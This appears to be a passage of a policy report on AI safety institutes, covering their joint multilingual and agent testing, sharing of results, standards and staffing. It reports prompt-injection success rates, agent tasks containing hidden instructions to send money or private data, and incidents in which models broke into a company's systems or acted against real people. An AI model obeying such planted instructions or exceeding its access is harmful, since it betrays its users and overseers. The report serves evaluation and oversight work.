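The institutes deliberately varied the instructions they gave a model on a reading test. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The British and Singaporean institutes gave it only basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 respectively. All three scores are valid. The American one is closer to what the model can do with help, and the others are closer to what it does when someone simply asks. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a safety threshold of 80, the model would have exceeded the threshold in the American test but passed as safe in the other two.

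### Ten languages

In the second exercise, in February 2025, members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round safeguards. Singapore ran the main tests, and each institute then had people review the answers in the languages it knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Most other languages scored slightly lower than English.

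The averages hid some large gaps. Japan ran its own tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text meant to override a model's instructions. The attacks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. An institute that tested only in English would have missed most of that weakness.

Native speakers also found mistakes in automated marking, in which a second AI model grades the answers. Japanese reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, but the automated judge had caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30 unacceptable answers. Across the languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway.

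Some prompts did not test the same thing in every country. One tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping a Canadian user would not have been wrong. Local experts therefore need to adapt a common test, which reduces the amount of work that sharing it saves.

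In the same exercise, members also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, and this time they agreed on their instructions to the model beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review quicker than in the pilot.

### Agents

Nine members, not including the United States, tested AI agents in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. In Singapore's part, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent would encounter a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average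 pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. These pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, could not use its tools.

Automated judges did worse with agents than they had with chatbots. They disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were generally more lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member of the Network.

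In the hacking tests, the British, Australian and European teams used the same basic setup and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's tests in 2026 showed that this finding did not hold for newer agents.

The published accounts also contradict each other. Seah and colleagues found that "Model E" did worse when the testers made its output more random, while "Model F" was unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Model F did worse and Model E was unaffected. The mistake matters little because both models are old and anonymous, but shared reports need a final check just as shared tests do.

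### Who runs the tests?

After the pilot, members mostly divided the work instead of repeating it, so fewer institutes got practice in running a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Singapore and Britain had a leading role every time, while the paper records no model runs by Kenya or Canada.

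Kenya's part did grow. In the second exercise its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the marking guides. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may leave out some of the smaller participants' work, and that Canada may have chosen its role. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This should be fairly cheap with open-weight models, and would better equip Kenya to repeat a test without Singapore.

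Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. Since then the Network has put more of its public effort into writing guidance.

### The 2026 guidance

NAAIMES's (the Network's new initials) *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators, such as firms that test models for customers, on existing tests that software can mark. It recommends that evaluators first write down why they are testing and what they want to measure. They should then reject tests that are too easy for the best models, or whose answers a model may have seen in training. They should try a small run before the full one, and afterwards keep complete logs and look for bugs and cheating.

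The Network's most precise advice is about finding the instructions and settings that bring out a model's ability. An evaluator who tries many versions on the same questions and reports the best score will overstate what the model can do, just as practising on the exam paper inflates a student's mark. The Network therefore suggests setting aside a handful of questions for early experiments, then using roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for tuning and keeping the other 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

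Scores based on fewer questions are less precise. An evaluator with 200 questions might report a score based on only 50. For a model that gets half of them right, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for the full set. The Network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

The guidance also addresses the pilot's conflicting scores. Evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but they may give models different instructions to find out what each can do at its best. Under that rule, the three institutes would have had to agree on how to extract a model's answer to a mathematics problem. They could have kept their different reading scores if they explained what each one measured.

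Critics can object that governments agreed only on the easy part. The guidance doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes agents, red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are among the institutes' main tools for studying dangerous models. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had urged the Network to choose work in which members could achieve more together than separately. They particularly recommended agreeing on companies' safety frameworks, which would be a larger achievement than a manual for automated tests.

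UK AISI can still do more than the agreed minimum, and a new testing firm would find much of that minimum demanding. But customers or governments might treat it as enough, even though a company could follow every step and still not know whether its agent would obey an instruction hidden in a web page.

### What members can tell one another

Few members see models before release, and those that do have good reasons not to pass on everything they learn. Thurnherr proposes that Britain and the United States decide what to share by asking whether the information could contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they would share it with the whole Network. They would withhold it if either answer is yes, or perhaps give it to one trusted ally, and decide unclear cases individually.

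On this basis, Thurnherr would have institutes freely share testing software, standards, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons on how to run an institute. Results for unreleased models, access to those models, and reports of cyber-attacks on developers would stay out of the Network for now. Detailed test methods and results for released models fall between these two groups, because a method for drawing out a dangerous ability could also help a criminal.

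The caution is reasonable, because every extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If each institute independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten would leak it would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A leak would also make developers less willing to cooperate.

The Network therefore cannot make up for lost access to new American models. But losing that access would do little harm to the Network's own work, because its first two exercises used only open-weight models and improving a marking guide does not require a developer's permission.

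### Australia and Canada

Britain has also signed closer agreements with individual members. On 25 May 2026 Kanishka Narayan was due to sign a memorandum in Canberra under which the British and Australian institutes would share information on frontier models, research findings and testing practice. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the memorandum will also "open the door" to staff exchanges.

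The agreement with Canada goes further. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, updates a 2024 partnership. The two governments plan to work on compatible security standards and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will also pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States).

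So far these agreements mostly supplement the Network. They let partners share the kind of information that Thurnherr would keep out of a group of ten, and the British government presented the Australian one as an addition to its work in the Network. But the Canadian announcement does not mention the Network, and it includes coordinated evaluations, which the Network has not published since July 2025. If Britain's joint testing moves to such partnerships, the Network could end up mainly publishing guidance.

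Moving the serious work into bilateral agreements would suit some members better than others. Ten members would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, and they are unlikely to sign them all. Kenya would lose the most, because it is not an old intelligence ally of Britain as Canada and Australia are.

### Standards, with and without China

Institutes may have more lasting influence if their methods become formal international standards, which governments can write into law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups of countries that could write these standards. The Seoul Declaration in the table is a statement on AI that ten countries and the EU signed in May 2024.

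| Who takes part | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad range of countries, through existing standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

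Existing standards bodies are slow because many countries have to agree, and they typically revise a standard only every five years. A test written for the models of 2021 would be of little use today. Like-minded countries can move faster, but other countries have less reason to accept the standards they set. Fort proposes using all three groups at once, with the institutes keeping the groups' work consistent.

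The Network has nearly the same members as Fort's group of Seoul signatories, except that it adds Kenya, and Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. China's absence is a serious gap because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Institutes can test these models without permission, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, but usually only after release. A working contact with Chinese testers might let the institutes report a flaw before the developer published the weights.

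Fort's example of incident plans is a sensible place to start, because rivals can agree on whom to call in an emergency without sharing secrets or values. The Trump administration treats China chiefly as a rival in AI and is unlikely to want much more.

### Can the channel survive Washington?

The same administration rejects global governance of AI and refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, but the United States has stayed in the Network. Its standards agency, NIST, announced the points of consensus in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the 2026 guidance draws more on a NIST document than on any other source. The joint tests of agents went ahead in 2025 even though the United States took no part and the Network had spent months without a settled chair.

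The technical channel has therefore survived, but it has a narrow purpose. In press accounts of how Britain regained access to new American models in the autumn of 2026, the Network played no part. Political cooperation was also happening outside the Network. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gathered like-minded ministers to discuss AI safety, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a call for control of frontier models at the United Nations.

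The Network's limited aims probably help to keep the United States in it. A government that rejects global rules can still accept a common way of scoring tests, because it remains free to ignore the results. If members tried to agree on which results should stop a release, the United States might well leave, and the Network would lose the government with the most influence over the leading developers.

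## How should a government choose when these purposes conflict?

The Network has kept the United States as a member partly by requiring little of it. Each institute makes similar trade-offs in its own work, because steps that serve one purpose can damage another and no institute has enough technical staff to pursue every purpose fully.

### Publishing results or keeping confidences

An institute that publishes a damaging result informs the public but may lose the trust of the company that supplied the model or the security agency that helped with the test. There is also a scientific reason for some secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to answer them, which would make the next score worthless.

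Even close partners can make different decisions about what to publish. When Britain and the United States tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, the US centre published its results on biology and UK AISI withheld its own.

General advice is easier to publish than a warning about a particular company. In November 2026, the directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the prime minister a letter that became public the next day. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That sentence doesn't name any company. A warning that one developer's safeguards had failed would be more useful to that developer's customers, but much riskier for the institute.

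There is no well-documented case of a developer withdrawing access because of something an institute published. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed which companies' models had acted against real people during its tests, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra within weeks. Anthropic left the institute out of its next Mythos launch, but the reason it gave concerned the US government. This is only mildly reassuring, because an offended company could retaliate quietly by sending its next model a little later.

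An institute can reduce the conflict by agreeing on rules for publication before anyone knows the results. For example, it could promise to publish each serious weakness after giving the developer a fixed time to repair it, as computer security researchers often do. Neither the developer nor a minister could then decide to publish only the flattering results.

### Working closely with developers

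On the day it renamed its institute in February 2025, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's AI model, Claude, could improve public services. Ministers hoped to sign similar agreements with other developers. A separate unit negotiated the deal, but the same announcement covered the renaming, and in it Anthropic's chief executive promised to keep working closely with the institute. The government was therefore checking a company's products while seeking its help with economic growth. The AI Security Institute has since signed its own research agreement with Google DeepMind.

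There is no public evidence that either relationship softened a finding. But a harsh report on Anthropic would now embarrass both the company and the ministers who chose it as a partner.

Araujo and colleagues warn that voluntary cooperation may work well enough to make governments less inclined to regulate. They suggest that institutes should protect their independence by being open about their work and leaving regulation to other agencies. Openness is the harder of the two for an institute that relies on confidential information from companies.

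The companies can also influence what an institute measures. For *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of specialists in AI evaluation, many of whom thought that current testing suited companies better than the public or regulators. Commercial pressure leads developers to concentrate on performance and on failures that would embarrass them. Outside testers could usually only prompt a model, without seeing its training data. By working closely with the companies, UK AISI has since gained better access, including to versions with the safeguards switched off. The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 would have been harder without that close relationship.

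### Launch dates and long research

Pre-deployment testing has to fit developers' launch dates, while research into better methods has no deadline and is easy to postpone. For example, UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards before the launch of GPT-5 led to improvements, but it used specialists who could have been studying a problem that affects every developer.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that less emphasis on testing before release would free staff for other work. This is plausible, but there are no public figures on how much research the institute has given up to meet launch dates. Some testing also serves both purposes, because people who test new models discover which methods no longer work. The conflict is probably sharpest in a small institute, where only one person may understand biological risks.

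### The narrower remit of 2025

Rishi Sunak's government had asked the British institute to study some of AI's effects on society as well as its dangers to security. According to Invezz's *Lockstep with US?*, the effects on society included the manipulation of public opinion and the risk that AI would reinforce biases when used in transport or the emergency services. The institute had invited grant applications on these subjects.

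In February 2025 the Labour government announced that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, and one of the team's first subjects would be how to stop abusers using AI to make sexual images of children. Kore and Dhawan record in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the institute also changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" in public descriptions of its work and removed references to "unequal outcomes".

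Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Reporters asked who would now monitor bias, and the government had not answered when Invezz published its article.

Rachovitsa (2025) argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration. The two governments had just refused to sign the Paris declaration. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, told scientists working with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Britain and the United States also proposed a new name for the Network, which other members at first rejected.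 In response to the tension, the director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

The timing fits Rachovitsa's explanation but does not establish the motive. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, maintained that it had focused on security from the start, and most of its early tests support that claim. If ministers hoped to please Washington, they gained no lasting protection, because nineteen months later the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute.

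The change was also smaller than some critics feared. The British institute went on to publish its large study of political persuasion, although Rachovitsa writes that both bodies now focus only on security risks. By October 2026 the Cabinet Office was treating AI that escapes human control as a threat to hospitals and utilities, and had asked the institute to help plan the response to incidents involving AI agents. Invezz had written that the institute no longer appeared to be studying AI that escapes human control.

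The institute did give up work on fairness, which matters to people whom an AI system wrongly refuses a job or a benefit. There is a reasonable case for leaving this work to universities and regulators, who can study discrimination without secret intelligence or early access to models, whereas few other bodies can test whether a model helps to build a weapon. But that case depends on somebody else doing the work, and the government should have named a successor when it narrowed the institute's remit. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes publish their ranked priorities and their reasons, so that everyone can see what remains uncovered.

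### Should the institute be tied to regulators?

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the effects of data and AI on society, proposed widening the AI Safety Institute's remit and giving it legal powers. Nine months later, the government narrowed the remit instead.

The proposal assumes that nobody can judge a general-purpose model's safety without knowing how people will use it. Researchers who test a drug know which patients will take it and for what illness, so they can weigh its benefits against its side effects. But the same AI model may be used in a classroom, a bank and a benefits office.

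The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted UK AISI to work with the regulators of particular industries on testing finished products. It suggested studying tools the government was already trying out on its own staff. It also wanted Parliament to give the institute and the regulators the right to see models, training data and documents, and the power to block a release or take an unsafe product off the market. Regulators of this kind typically cost more than £100 million a year, so AI companies might have to pay a levy, as drug companies and banks do.

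Working with regulators is the strongest part of the plan. British policy has relied on existing regulators since 2022, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an account of the country's AI regulation. Those regulators need people who understand the models. The institute and regulators could begin joint tests without a new law, but every team a regulator asked for would take staff from other work.

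The case for a power to block releases is more mixed. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing is "only meaningful" if the state can refuse approval, but developers have fixed serious weaknesses without that threat. It also cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide access to their newest models, but by July 2026 the leading three were providing it. However, a voluntary system is weakest when a developer refuses to delay a profitable release, and only a legal power would help then.

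That power would also change how companies behave towards the institute. A developer that now shows testers an unfinished model might consult its lawyers first if the same testers could stop the launch. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in separating testing from regulation, but also in combining them, because rules tend to be better informed when experts and regulators share an agency. Giving the decision to a separate regulator would preserve only part of the institute's relationship with developers, because companies would know that its findings were going to the regulator.

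### What other governments have chosen

The EU has come closest to the arrangement the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

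The British institute lacks these powers but has far more staff than the office has to use them. Forty of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. At least two of the office's staff left for the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

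Legal duties also don't guarantee that officials hear of a danger first. The AI Act's obligations already applied to developers in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, although the office could not yet enforce them. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the new powers will change this.

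The other governments in the table chose bodies that mainly advise and test. The budgets come from an October 2024 comparison by Araujo and colleagues and cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the institutes by size. A dash marks an institute founded after that comparison.

| Jurisdiction | Main purpose | Home in government when founded | Budget | Powers and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
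| EU | Enforcing the AI Act, including evaluation of general-purpose models | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Can compel access, order changes and impose fines |
| Japan | Evaluation and standards | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Unclear | No regulatory power; voluntary access |
| Singapore | Research; leads much of the Network's multilingual testing | Digital Trust Centre, an existing research body | US$37 million to set up, in 2022 | Advisory; partnerships with leading developers, according to Rachovitsa |
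| Canada | Evaluation and research | Innovation ministry | C$50 million | Advisory; plans to explore coordinated evaluations with Britain |
| South Korea | Evaluation and research | A state-funded electronics research institute | – | Advisory; takes part in the Network's joint tests |
| France | Evaluation, with more emphasis on innovation | Shared between the national security secretariat and the economy ministry | Unclear | Advisory; takes part in the Network's joint tests |
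| India | Safety research suited to Indian conditions | Electronics and IT ministry | – | Advisory; not a member of the Network |
| Australia | Testing and advice to government | Industry department | – | Advisory; shares information on frontier models with Britain |

Most of these governments cannot afford to copy the British institute, and doing so would add little. Araujo and colleagues expect diminishing returns as more institutes run the same general tests. They suggest that each country specialise in what it already does well. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential equipment for the chip industry, could study how to govern computing power, while Britain and Canada could use their pools of AI researchers. Singapore's work on testing in many languages shows that a small country can lead in a field that larger countries neglect.

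Specialisation also makes a country dependent on others. If it studies only computing power, it will need others to tell it what a new model can do, and they may not be free to share what they know.

### Dividing 40 people

In an example with invented figures, a mid-sized country has an institute with 40 technical staff and voluntary access to unreleased models. Its government scores the importance of four kinds of work: 16 for testing those models, 10 for research, 8 for advice to ministers and 6 for foreign partnerships.

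Each extra person in a team adds less than the one before, because the first recruits take on the most useful jobs. If one more person adds value equal to the work's importance divided by the number of people already doing it, the institute should divide its staff in proportion to importance. The importance scores add up to 40, the same as the number of staff, so the institute assigns 16 people to testing, 10 to research, 8 to advice and 6 to partnerships.

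If developers then withdraw access for six months, the institute can no longer test unreleased models or advise developers on safeguards they have not yet launched. If the 16 testers have nothing else to do, it loses eight years of staff time, a fifth of its total for the year. It can still research open-weight models and work with other institutes on shared methods. Its advisers can still brief ministers, but they learn about new AI abilities only when everyone else does.

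If the government sees the break coming, it can divide the staff differently. Suppose that it must fix the teams at the start of each year and that testers cannot change jobs. A break that is certain to happen halves the importance of testing, from 16 to 8. An even chance of a break reduces it by a quarter, to 12. The institute then divides its 40 people in proportion to the new scores:

| Chance of a six-month break during the year | Testing | Research | Advice | Partnerships |
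|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | 14.7 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Certain | 10 | 12.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Even with a 50 per cent chance of losing access for half the year, a government would move fewer than three people out of testing. Worry about access is therefore no reason to abandon testing if the government still thinks the work is important.

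A government may gain more by making its testers adaptable. Suppose they can test released models during a break, and this work is half as valuable. The break then wastes the equivalent of four years of staff time instead of eight. Even if the break is certain, the best size for the testing team is about 13 people instead of 10. Tools that work on any model, and staff who already know the main open-weight ones, would make that switch easier.

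The example's most serious omission is that it treats the four kinds of work as separate. Ministers may listen to the advisers, and foreign institutes may want to cooperate, because the country has testers who have seen the newest models. Suppose that half the value of advice and partnerships depends on the testing team. With no risk of a break, the best division becomes 23 testers, 10 researchers, 4 advisers and 3 people on partnerships. If a six-month break is certain, and the testers' reputation counts for nothing while it lasts, the institute should still keep about 16 testers, as many as it had in the first version with no risk.

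The best division therefore depends at least as much on whether testing earns the institute trust as on the chance of losing access. The evidence on trust is mixed. British ministers cited the institute's tests of Mythos when they wrote to businesses, which gave their warning authority. But Geoffrey Irving's advice on the Seoul commitments drew on his general expertise, and the Network's work on methods has relied largely on open-weight models. A government could learn more by asking its ministers and foreign partners which of the institute's work they use, and whether they would still want it if the institute saw new models only after release.

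The example also assumes that every month of access is worth the same. But a government is most likely to restrict a model because it is unusually dangerous, so a break in access may cover the models an institute most needs to test. A team of only four advisers cannot cover biology, cyber-attacks and loss of control in any depth, and one resignation could leave a subject with no adviser. The government also has some control over the chance of a break. A minister who negotiates a maximum delay with Washington may protect more of the testers' time than any change to the staffing plan would.
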